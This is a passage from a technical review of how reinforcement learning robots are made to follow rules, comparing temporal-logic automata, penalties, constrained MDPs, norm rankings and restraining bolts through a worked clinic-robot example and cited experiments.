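In the basic version, a move earns a reward whenever it takes the automaton into an accepting set. Li and colleagues found that this could fail when the robot had to alternate between two places, a and b, since it could collect reward without completing the cycle. They rearranged the automaton and gave the reward only when its state changed. The robot then had to go to a, on to b and back again to earn the reward twice. They also mention another remedy, a function that tracks which accepting sets the robot has yet to visit.

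### The clinic's hard rule

In the hard version of the clinic study, a run must satisfy the task and the waste rule together:

$$\varphi_{\text{hard}} = \varphi_{\text{task}} \land \Box(\text{Waste} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{FD}).$$

Reaching an accepting state adds 1.0 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.1. The reward has no term for waste. The automaton enforces the rule, because after a breach the run can't reach an accepting state again and the robot forfeits every later +1.0 reward.

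Xiao and colleagues illustrate the rule with the robot that breaks off a delivery to treatment room c and takes waste to the front desk. They refer to Li, Cai and Xiao's earlier paper for the results of the hard version, and their own reward curve and trajectories come from the soft version. Their example therefore shows what the designers wanted the robot to do, but not how often it reached the desk in time.

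That detour fits the formula only if "next" means the next labelled place, and one detail of the method seems to support this reading. Li and colleagues add an entry to the histories they feed to the network only when a new label or automaton state occurs. Walking through six unlabelled cells adds no entry, so "front desk" can directly follow "waste" in the label history.

Li and colleagues define "next" as the next time step, and the product updates the automaton after every move. Shortening the history changes the network's input, but the automaton still counts an unlabelled cell as a step without the FD label. For "next" to mean "the next labelled place", the designers would have to stop updating the automaton in unlabelled cells. Even then, a robot that crossed the charging station on its way to the desk would break the rule.

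Over many visits, the robot is likely to break the literal rule even if the desk is right beside the bin. It misses the desk one time in ten, and the bin holds hazardous waste on one visit in ten, so each visit carries a 1% risk of a breach. After 69 visits, the chance of no breach is just under one half. If the visits never end, the robot breaks the rule almost surely (with probability one). Further training can't change this, because motor errors cause the misses.

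The robot can comply only by staying away from the bin. In the model, a label belongs to the cell the robot occupies, so "Waste" can become true only when the robot visits the bin. A robot that never goes there satisfies the formula and leaves the waste where it is. If the layout offers another route for deliveries, training on the literal formula will tend to favour that route.

### Repairing the waste rule

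The "until" version of the rule, which puts disposal before deliveries and charging, is

$$\Box\big(\text{Waste} \rightarrow (\neg(a \lor c \lor \text{Chrg})\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{FD})\big).$$

A robot that keeps heading for the desk gets there with probability one despite its slips, so this rule can hold over an endless run. However, the label "a" is true whenever the robot is in treatment room a, so a sideways slip through that room's open door would count as a breach. Designers can avoid this by adding a label for the act of delivering supplies. The formula sets no time limit, so a robot that wandered the hallway for an hour before reaching the desk would comply.

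The rule $\Box(\text{Waste} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,k]}\text{FD})$ closes that gap by giving the robot a deadline of $k$ moves to reach the desk after each detection. Suppose the desk is three moves away along a corridor and a failed move leaves the robot where it is. The probabilities then follow from the number of successful moves.

| Deadline | Chance of missing one deadline | Chance of at least one miss in 100 detections |
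|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 27.1% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 moves | 0.86% | 58% |
| 8 moves | 0.0023% | 0.23% |

A deadline of eight moves would probably satisfy a clinic manager. But if the rule begins with "always" and detections never stop, even this deadline will almost surely be missed at some point, because each detection carries some chance of missing it. A clinic that wants a deadline therefore has to limit the rule to a stated period of service or accept a stated probability of missing the deadline.

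An ordinary automaton can track the deadline with a counter. It needs one state for "idle", eight for the number of moves left and one for "breached". It can ignore a second detection that occurs while the robot is on its way, because one visit to the desk fulfils both duties and the older one expires first.

### Rules with time windows

Wang and colleagues add a clock to the automaton and write rules in metric interval temporal logic, an extension of LTL in which operators can have time windows. The formula $\Diamond_{[10,15]}a$ is true now if $a$ becomes true between 10 and 15 steps from now. In the matching automaton, some transitions can occur only during a set time window. A visit outside the window sends the automaton to a sink state, where the robot receives no further reward.

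Their partially observable test used a 10 by 10 grid. The robot had to visit *a* between steps 10 and 15 and then *b* between steps 25 and 30. It moved as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. Its position readings were as noisy as in Li and colleagues' grid. Moves carried no penalty, completing both visits on time earned 100, and any violation ended the episode with a reward of 0.

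Wang and colleagues state that all runs of their policy satisfy the time limits "by construction". But they also report that the robot succeeded in about 90% of a large number of trials and occasionally violated the limits because of random movements and observations, which contradicts that claim. Building the time limits into the model ensures that the automaton registers a late arrival, not that the robot arrives on time. If rounds were independent and each succeeded 90% of the time, a robot repeating the job would complete ten rounds without a violation only about 35% of the time.

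The written formula again differs from the task. It is

$$\Box\Diamond_{[10,15]}a \land \Box\Diamond_{[25,30]}b.$$

The "always" starts a new 10-to-15-step window at every step of the run. From step 10 onwards, the robot must therefore visit a at least once in every six consecutive steps, and from step 25 onwards the same applies to b. It could do this only if a and b were at most three moves apart. The described task counts both windows from the start of the run, so its formula is $\Diamond_{[10,15]}a \land \Diamond_{[25,30]}b$, and the experiment tests this version.

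Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their automaton measures all time windows on one global clock, which limits it when events need their own windows. Waste disposal needs its own window because its deadline is counted from the moment the robot finds the waste, which nobody can know in advance. The simple counter therefore suits the clinic better than the timed automaton in its present form.

### What the automaton guarantees

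Xiao and colleagues attribute their guarantee to model checking, which systematically compares a system's possible runs with a formula. The automaton provides half of this check by tracking the formula. It enters "breached" exactly when the sequence of labels violates the formula, so it detects real breaches reliably only if the labels are right. If the waste sensor missed one hazardous load in ten, the automaton would register perfect compliance while those loads stayed in the bin.

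The other half would be calculating, on a known model, how likely the robot's policy is to satisfy the formula. Training omits this calculation and searches for a policy with a high expected reward, but such a policy can violate a formula that another policy satisfies. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points to proofs that Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state, cannot capture LTL requirements in a way that guarantees a reward-maximising policy satisfies the formula. The product model removes part of this difficulty by storing the relevant history in $q$, but discounting creates another difficulty.

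Suppose the clinic robot has two routes for each cycle. The short one passes the open door of the storage room and carries a 5% risk of slipping inside, while the long one is safe. The robot receives +1.0 per cycle and nothing after a breach, and it incurs the same movement penalty on either route. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Li and colleagues used in a grid world, each extra move in a cycle multiplies the value of what follows by 0.98, while the risk at the door multiplies it by 0.95. A two-move detour preserves about 96% of the value, so the best policy takes it, but a three-move detour preserves only 94%, so the best policy goes past the door. Over an endless run, the robot then almost surely enters the storage room, even though a safe route was available.

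In this method, the only deterrent to breaching the "hard" limit is therefore the discounted reward that the robot loses after a breach. Raising the discount factor increases that loss. At 0.999, the robot would accept a detour of up to 51 moves to avoid one. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes a family of algorithms built on this idea. Each has one or more settings that relax the formula, and as the settings approach a limit, the learned policy becomes optimal for the formula itself. This result concerns fully observed MDPs. A designer who fixes the settings in advance also can't be sure that they are close enough to the limit for a given building.

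The penalty for each move can make a breach even more attractive. In the clinic, the penalties for a cycle of more than ten moves exceed its +1.0 reward. If a breach ended the episode, as it does in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the robot would increase its total reward by entering the storage room, because it would avoid further penalties. Designers can prevent this by continuing the penalties after a breach or by making the reward for acceptance large enough to offset the penalties for a full cycle.

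### Learning from a finite number of trials

Even an ideal learning algorithm is limited when the environment is unknown. Yang and colleagues studied this limit using a standard criterion called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure rate $\delta$, a PAC algorithm must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of trials it needs may grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, and may not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

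They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard for an LTL formula if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Stay out of the storage room for the next 1,000 moves" meets this condition, but "never enter the storage room" and "eventually reach the charger" do not.

The proof rests on two environments that look alike. In both, the robot starts in a state $g$ and has two actions, each of which usually leaves it there. In the first environment, action 1 leads to a good state $h$ with a small probability $p$, and action 2 leads to a bad state $q$ with the same probability. In the second, the actions are swapped. A robot that always takes the right action reaches $h$ with probability one and never enters $q$. But until it has seen at least one exit from $g$, it can only guess which action is right. Yang and colleagues derive from this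 that the number of trials $N$ must satisfy

$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 32 trials if $p$ is 0.05, 1,609 if $p$ is 0.001 and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ is unknown and may be arbitrarily small, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough. A time limit removes the difficulty because a slip with a one-in-a-million chance per move is certain to happen eventually in an endless run but hardly matters over 1,000 moves.

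Yang and colleagues also ran several published learning algorithms on the example, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. In each case the algorithm eventually learned a good policy, but the number of samples it needed rose steeply as $p$ fell. A user who doesn't know $p$ therefore can't tell when to stop training.

Designers can get around the theorem in several ways, each with a drawback. They can limit the rule to a fixed period, but this produces unwieldy formulas in plain LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" is a conjunction of 100 terms. They can use an algorithm that reports its own error bound, but the bound may be 1, which gives no information about the policy. Or they can give the algorithm facts about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* lists what earlier methods needed, such as the smallest nonzero transition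 probability or a map of which transitions are possible.

The designers of the simulated clinic know that the smallest probability in the motion model is 0.05, so if a move could lead into the storage room, 100 attempts would fail to reveal it only 0.6% of the time. In a real building, someone would have to justify that figure. The clinic robot also can't be sure which cell it was in when it made each attempt, and the PAC results for MDPs do not cover this uncertainty.

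Partial observability makes planning difficult even when every probability is known. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) considers whether a POMDP has a policy that satisfies a temporal formula almost surely. In general the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. If the policy may use only finite memory, an algorithm exists, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper presents shortcuts that made the analysis practical for several well-known robotics examples. Any real robot has finite memory, so for a small clinic with a known model, such an analysis could support the guarantee that training alone doesn't provide.

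### When no policy can satisfy the formula

For a fully observed model with known probabilities, a planner can test in advance whether a formula is achievable. It searches the product for an accepting end component, which is a group of states with a set of permitted actions in each. By taking only those actions, the robot can keep visiting every state in the group forever without any risk of leaving. The group also contains a member of every accepting set, so once inside, the robot can satisfy the formula with probability one. If the product contains no such component, every policy satisfies the formula with probability zero. Under the literal waste rule, no accepting end component includes the bin, because each visit there may end in "breached".

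A planner that only maximises the probability of success cannot rank policies when that probability is zero for all of them. *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (2017) handles this case and also minimises the cost of the robot's initial approach and of the cycle it then repeats. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) relaxes the product so that the automaton may advance even when the labels don't permit it, and adds a cost for each such violation to the cost of moving. *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (2020) separates hard from soft LTL constraints and replans while the robot is moving.

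In the clinic, a relaxed product would penalize the robot for missing a deadline and let it keep earning rewards afterwards, which is much more useful than a trap state. But the robot can sometimes gain more reward by breaking a rule than it loses to a finite penalty, so the designers would have to decide which rules they are willing to relax.

The trap also leaves contrary-to-duty obligations without effect, even when someone else causes the breach. Robohub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* gives the example of a driver who must keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and should slow down if the one behind comes closer. In an automaton for the ten-metre rule, the other driver's approach triggers the trap, and slowing down then earns no reward. Similarly, if standing still carries no penalty and moving carries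 a penalty of 0.1, the best plan for a clinic robot that has slipped into the storage room is to stay there. Designers can add automaton states for "inside, must leave" and "left and reported", but they then have to rank the breaches themselves, as for Neufeld's merchant.

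## Soft limits: penalties, budgets and priorities

A trap state makes every breach equally bad and final. A clinic may prefer a softer rule that lets the robot finish something urgent before dealing with the waste, and still gives it an incentive to comply after a breach. Designers mainly build such a rule by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each breach, setting a budget for the expected amount of breach, or ranking the rules above the task so that task reward only breaks ties.

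### A price on delay

With penalties, the robot maximises a modified reward

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_i w_i\,c_i(s,a),$$

where $c_i(s,a)$ measures the breach of rule $i$ and $w_i$ is the price of that breach. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this reward. If training succeeds, the policy makes the best trade available at those prices, but nothing limits how often the robot breaks a rule.

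In the soft version of their clinic study, Xiao and colleagues remove the waste rule from the formula and rely on the penalty of 0.01 for each move of delay. They leave the other rewards unchanged, so the robot loses this 0.01 in addition to the usual 0.1 per move.

The reward levelled off during training, and Xiao and colleagues show two trajectories from the resulting policy. In both, the robot travels from treatment room d to the equipment room, then to treatment room c, and then towards the charger, with some back-and-forth movement where its motors slip. In one trajectory the bin holds no medical waste. In the other, the robot detects waste as it passes the bin on its way to the charger. It keeps to its usual route for a while, then collects the waste and takes it to the front desk. The trajectories show that the policy can do both jobs, but two examples can't establish how long waste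 usually waits or how many loads reach the desk, and Xiao and colleagues give no figures for either.

The paper's example of a robot that recharges before disposal is an illustration, not a recorded run. The paper attributes the robot's choice to the risk of an empty battery, but the rewards it lists include no penalty for one. Under those rewards, the choice depends on how many moves each order of the two tasks takes.

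Suppose the robot has just found waste and has to visit the charger and the desk, then finish at the equipment room. The charger is two moves away and the desk is three. The charger and the desk are three moves apart, and the equipment room is four moves from the charger and three from the desk. The table leaves out slips and discounting.

| Order | Total moves | Moves while waste waits | Cost with a penalty of 0.01 | Cost with a penalty of 0.2 |
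|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger, then desk | 8 | 5 | 0.85 | 1.80 |
| Desk, then charger | 10 | 3 | 1.03 | 1.60 |

At a penalty of 0.01, the robot recharges first because that saves two moves. At 0.2, one move of delay is penalized as much as two ordinary moves, so the robot goes to the desk first. Its choice changes at 0.1. The designers have changed only the penalty, and the waste is equally dangerous in both cases.

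Raising the penalty further gives the robot a reason to avoid the bin, because the penalty starts when the robot detects waste, and it detects waste only if it visits the bin. Without waste, the trip from the bin to the charger and on to the equipment room takes six moves. Finding waste therefore adds four moves and three moves of delay, which together cost 1.0 at a penalty of 0.2. The robot finds waste on one visit in ten, so visiting the bin has an expected cost of 0.1, the same as one extra move. Above 0.2, the robot does better taking a route that is one move longer and misses the bin. On this floor plan, the penalty has its intended effect only between 0.1 and 0.2.

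Discounting can also make abandoning the waste worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.98, a penalty of 0.01 on every future move adds up to only $0.01/(1-0.98) = 0.5$. In a larger building, if reaching the desk required a detour of more than about five moves, the robot would get a higher return by accepting the penalty forever.

### Weighing norms against each other

Kasenberg and Scheutz used prices to settle conflicts between norms in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*. Each norm is an LTL formula with a weight. At every step the agent either keeps a norm or suspends it, and suspending it costs its weight. While a norm is suspended, its automaton stays in its current state, so a breach doesn't lead to a trap. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected violation cost

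$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\,x_{i,t},$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is 1 if the agent suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

The method was tested on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. Its norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to interrupt someone who is speaking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200), and not to let people get injured (40,000). The discount factor is 0.99.

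In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty is $1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701$ for waiting and 200 for vacuuming the puddle. The robot waits, and cleans the other room if the person makes a mess there.

In another case, there is broken glass on the floor. The person enters the room with probability 0.125 per step, so leaving the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of at least $1 + 40{,}000 \times 0.125 = 5{,}001$. The robot vacuums up the glass because the resulting damage carries a penalty of only 200.

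The last scenario lets the robot warn the person, who is on the phone. The call has a 0.8 probability of still being in progress when the robot arrives. Interrupting it adds an expected penalty of $5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 = 3.96$, and leaving the glass on the floor forever adds $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

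This last decision depends on the discount factor as well as the weights. At 0.999, leaving the glass forever would have a violation cost of 1,000, so the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. Their weights have an advantage over the clinic's penalty because they compare norms only with other norms. The planner minimises violation cost first, and a designer can add a task reward to choose among the remaining actions. However, the method requires known transition probabilities and full observation of the state, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

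### Budgets and the price that enforces them

A clinic manager may find it hard to say what a move of delay is worth but easy to say how much delay is acceptable. A constrained MDP lets the designers specify the second number. It adds a cost function and a budget $d$ to an ordinary MDP and asks for

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the policy's expected cumulative reward and $J_C$ is its expected cumulative cost. The cost could be the number of moves that waste spends waiting. It can also reflect severity, as in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), where it combines the probability of a collision with the harm the collision would do.

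A common way to solve the problem is to turn the budget into a price with the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

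The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy stays below it.

This example uses the floor plan above and a budget of four waiting moves per load on average. The penalty weight starts at 0.01, and the step size is 0.05.

| Update | Price | Robot's choice | Waiting moves | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
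| 1 | 0.01 | Charger first | 5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | Charger first | 5 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.11 | Desk first | 3 | 0.06 |

The penalty weight then keeps moving around 0.10, where the two orders score the same. Going to the charger first always exceeds the budget, and going to the desk first always leaves part of it unused. The best policy chooses between them at random with equal probability, so loads wait four moves on average. A nurse could therefore see the robot take one load straight to the desk and, in identical circumstances, leave the next one waiting.

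The budget limits only the average. If 99 loads waited three moves each and the hundredth waited 103, the average would still be four. In a constrained POMDP (CPOMDP), the average is also taken over the states the robot might be in. The limit also applies only to the finished policy. The robot in the table exceeded its budget in the first two rounds, while the penalty was still too low.

A budget of zero is a hard limit, because costs can't be negative and their average is zero only if the probability of a breach is zero. But if a slip can cause a breach whatever the robot does, no policy meets the budget and the multiplier grows without bound.

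### A moral principle as a constraint

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), object to putting ethics into the reward for two reasons. Small changes to the reward can cause large changes in behaviour, as the clinic example shows. A single reward also puts the task and the ethics on one scale, which hides how much of one is traded for the other. In their approach, a decision-making model describes the task, and a separate moral principle $\rho$ classifies each policy as moral or immoral. The system then looks for the moral policy with the highest value.

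To compute that policy, they describe it by its occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The planner maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a) \sum_{s'} R(s,a,s')$$

subject to $\mu(s,a) \ge 0$ and, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_{a'} \mu(s',a') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a).$$

In this formulation, $R(s,a,s')$ already includes the probability of reaching $s'$. The second condition keeps the values of $\mu$ consistent, because the robot can act in a state $s'$ only if it started there, with probability $p_0(s')$, or reached it from a previous state. The problem is linear, so standard software can solve it. Dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the sum of $\mu$ over all actions in $s$ gives the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in $s$. The moral principle becomes one or more extra constraints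 on $\mu$.

Svegliato and colleagues wrote constraints for simplified versions of three ethical theories. In divine command theory, an act is wrong if a divine authority forbids it. They represent this with a set of forbidden states $F$ and require

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s,\ a \text{ and } f \in F.$$

This limit is hard, so the policy may never take an action that could lead to a forbidden state, however large the reward. If the clinic's storage room were forbidden, the robot could not move past its open door, because it might slip inside. The automaton method allowed that move whenever the shortcut was valuable enough. If every route to the patients passed the door, no policy would satisfy the constraint. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developers to reconsider the design.

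Their second theory is that of prima facie duties, which can conflict and outweigh one another. Neglecting a duty $\delta$ in state $s'$ carries a penalty $\varphi(\delta,s')$, and the policy has to keep the expected total within a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{\delta \in \Delta_{s'}} \varphi(\delta,s') \le \tau,$$

where $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties neglected in $s'$. This is a budget. For virtue ethics, which asks how a virtuous person would act, the policy may take only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state. That constraint is also hard.

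They tested all three on a simulated car that crosses a city as quickly as it can. The car can drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. Each road has heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2 and light traffic otherwise. "Hazardous" driving means exceeding the limit, and "inconsiderate" driving means going at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. The price of morality is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best unconstrained policy and that of the best moral one. The table gives it as a percentage of the unconstrained value for three journeys.

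| Constraint | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazardous driving | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| No hazardous or inconsiderate driving | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Copy cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

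Copying cautious drivers and banning hazardous and inconsiderate driving have the same price, 94.43%, which comes from a long detour. The choice of moral theory therefore mattered less here than the behaviour the designers wrote into it. In the journey that Svegliato and colleagues illustrate with a tolerance of 9, the car used up its allowance on the first road, where it drove at the speed limit through heavy pedestrian traffic and sometimes exceeded it in light traffic. The tolerance limited the total neglect but not who would bear the risk, which in this case fell on the people on one street.

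Seven planning and robotics experts also programmed the car both by defining duties and a tolerance and by editing the reward. The car was allowed at most one lapse per journey on average, either speeding in light pedestrian traffic or driving at the limit in heavy traffic, and was never to speed in heavy traffic. Every policy built from duties and a tolerance met these requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. When the experts edited the reward instead, most policies either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow. Development took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 with the reward.

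Seven people is a small sample, and the main requirement was a budget, which suits a tool that accepts budgets directly. The result still supports the criticism of rewards, because even specialists couldn't reliably find the right penalty for breaking a clearly stated rule. The planner in these experiments had a complete model of the city and full observation. Svegliato and colleagues say their approach can also use a POMDP, but they did not test one.

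### Putting the rules in order

People often agree that one rule matters more than another without being able to say how much more. A lexicographic ordering needs only the ranking. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. If $V_1$ is the value function for the most important rule, $V_2$ for the next and so on, the planner starts with the set $\Pi_1$ of all policies and repeatedly narrows it:

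$$\Pi_{i+1} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_i} V_i^{\pi}.$$

The task has the lowest priority, so its reward decides only between policies that are equally good on every rule. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents a family of learning algorithms for problems with ranked objectives and proves that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies.

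A robot can apply the same idea to individual actions. Alcaraz describes a version from Neufeld's earlier work in which the agent learns one table of expected violations and another of expected reward. The agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. When the robot's movements can slip, exact ties in expected violations are rare. If one route has 0.050 expected violations and another has 0.049, a strict ordering selects the second even if it is twice as long.

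A threshold can prevent this by treating every action that is good enough on a rule as equally acceptable. But the Bellman equation, which Q-learning relies on, no longer applies with thresholds. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees and that some agents never reached their goal. It proposes fixes that improve performance in many cases.

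### Restraining bolts

Penalties of the right sizes can also enforce a ranking. This idea grew out of the restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019. A bolt is a list of temporal formulas over finite runs, each with a reward that the agent collects when its behaviour satisfies the formula.

Rewarding an agent for compliance causes problems when norms are conditional. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. Logically, the car satisfies this rule whenever there are no pedestrians, so it can collect rewards by staying on an empty road and never reaching its destination. In some settings, the agent either puts off its task in this way or ignores the norm, whatever the size of the reward.

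Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, solved this problem by penalizing violations instead. For the clinic, a formula for a missed disposal deadline could be

$$\Diamond\big(\text{Waste} \land (\neg\text{FD}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{Late})\big),$$

where "Late" becomes true when the time is up. An automaton watches for this pattern. After a violation, the agent pays the penalty and the automaton resets, so it can count the next violation too. Nothing corresponds to the trap state, and a separate formula can penalize a robot that fails to leave the storage room after slipping in.

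The designers still had to find the penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, presented by the same team (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) at IJCAI in 2025, shows how to calculate them. Each norm becomes a separate objective in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), and the designers rank the norms. An algorithm then computes every policy that would be optimal under some combination of penalties, identifies the one that respects the ranking, and finds the smallest penalties that make it optimal.

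They prove four results, all for finite, fully observed MDPs:

1. If one policy is the best possible on every norm at once, it minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm.
2. Such a policy exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms.
3. If the norms conflict, a policy that respects the ranking still exists.
4. Any policy that is optimal under the calculated penalties respects the ranking.

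The guarantee therefore applies to optimal policies and discounted counts of violations. It doesn't cover an agent that has not finished learning, and a violation in the distant future adds little to the count.

The experiments used the merchant who has to cross dangerous areas to reach a market. In the first experiment, the merchant's top priority was to arrive before sunset and its second was to avoid danger. With only the ban on danger, it circled near its home until time ran out. When it had both norms, ranked in that order, it crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and stayed out of the next, although that meant collecting fewer resources.

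The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the less important norm had the larger penalty. A penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by breaking the norm. The merchant already had a reason to reach the market, where it could sell its goods, whereas the dangerous areas offered a profitable shortcut. A designer who set penalties in proportion to moral importance would have wrongly given the larger one to missing the deadline.

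The second experiment added the contrary-to-duty obligation to hand over the goods if attacked. Neufeld and colleagues also forced the merchant to move towards the market so that it wouldn't stay at home. The penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to hand over the goods. The merchant obeyed the duty in the unavoidable area and again stayed out of the other one.

In the third experiment, the merchant was not allowed to cut wood. After 15 steps, a permission let it cut wood if it had none. Cutting wood carried a penalty of 88.1, which the permission cancelled exactly when it applied. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second after the permission came into force, and then obeyed the ban. This is how a strong permission should work, since using it carries no net penalty, whereas postponing disposal in the clinic does.

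In the worst case, the number of policies the calculation must compare grows exponentially with the number of states. The conflict experiment, with two norms on a small map, took about two and a half hours on one processor core.

### When a strict ranking goes too far

A year later, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, pointed out a more basic problem with strict rankings. If a self-driving car's highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions, the car will stay parked, because every trip carries some risk of a collision. The clinic robot would have the same problem if "never enter the storage room" came first and every route to a patient passed the room's open door.

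Their remedy is to weaken the ranking. They score each policy by

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average total reward}}{\text{highest possible reward}} + \sum_i b^{\,k_i} f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the average share of possible violations of norm $i$ that the agent avoids and $k_i$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. A very large $b$ gives a strict ranking. With a smaller $b$, a big improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight decline on a major one. A search program tries out different penalties, trains agents with them, and keeps the penalties whose agents score best.

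They tested this in Pac-Man with two conflicting norms. The more important one requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and the other forbids eating ghosts, so the best outcome is eating one ghost per game. They trained neural networks with two standard algorithms: proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, and a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates action values.

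| Agent | Games in which it ate no ghost in time | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no norms | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% |
| PPO, both norms | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| DQN, both norms | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |

With the same penalties, PPO came close to the ideal but DQN failed badly. So good penalties don't guarantee good behaviour if the learning algorithm can't find the right policy. The search also required training 500 agents for this pair of norms, each for around five hours on one core. In a similar test, a stricter ranking only marginally improved compliance with the top norm and led to many more violations of the lower one.

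Neufeld and colleagues also criticise a 2024 method by Xiao, Li and Wang for rewarding compliance with a single LTL formula, because this encourages procrastination. The objection is weaker against the clinic's reward, since the robot earns its +1.0 only by progressing through its delivery cycle and can't collect rewards just by keeping away from waste.

### Ranking breaches by severity

The methods of Neufeld and colleagues assume that the agent sees the true state. In *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning*, Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum rank violations by severity for teams of agents that don't see it. Their method extends the decentralised POMDP, in which several agents work towards a shared goal and each acts on its own partial observations.

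Gasparini and colleagues object that numerical penalties commit the "additive fallacy". If every breach has a numerical penalty, enough minor breaches will outweigh a grave one. Security classifications don't work this way, because leaking one top-secret document is worse than leaking any number of restricted ones. They therefore sort violations into levels.

In one example, a drone, a helicopter and patrol boats guard a harbour. The drone should watch the restricted area and keep its own position secret. If the drone isn't watching the area, the helicopter should. If an unauthorised boat appears, someone must intercept it or at least report it. Failing to intercept the boat is worse than leaving the area unwatched, which is worse than revealing the drone's position.

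The planner ranks every possible situation from 1, for full compliance, to 15. If the drone leaves its post to intercept the boat while the helicopter watches the area, it commits two minor breaches and the situation ranks 3. If someone reports the boat but nobody intercepts it, there is only one breach, yet the situation ranks 6. Using these ranks as penalties would bring back the additive fallacy, since two steps at rank 3 would add up to the same penalty as one at rank 6. The planner instead solves a sequence of linear programs. It reduces the most serious violations as far as possible, fixes that result as a constraint, and moves on to the next level.

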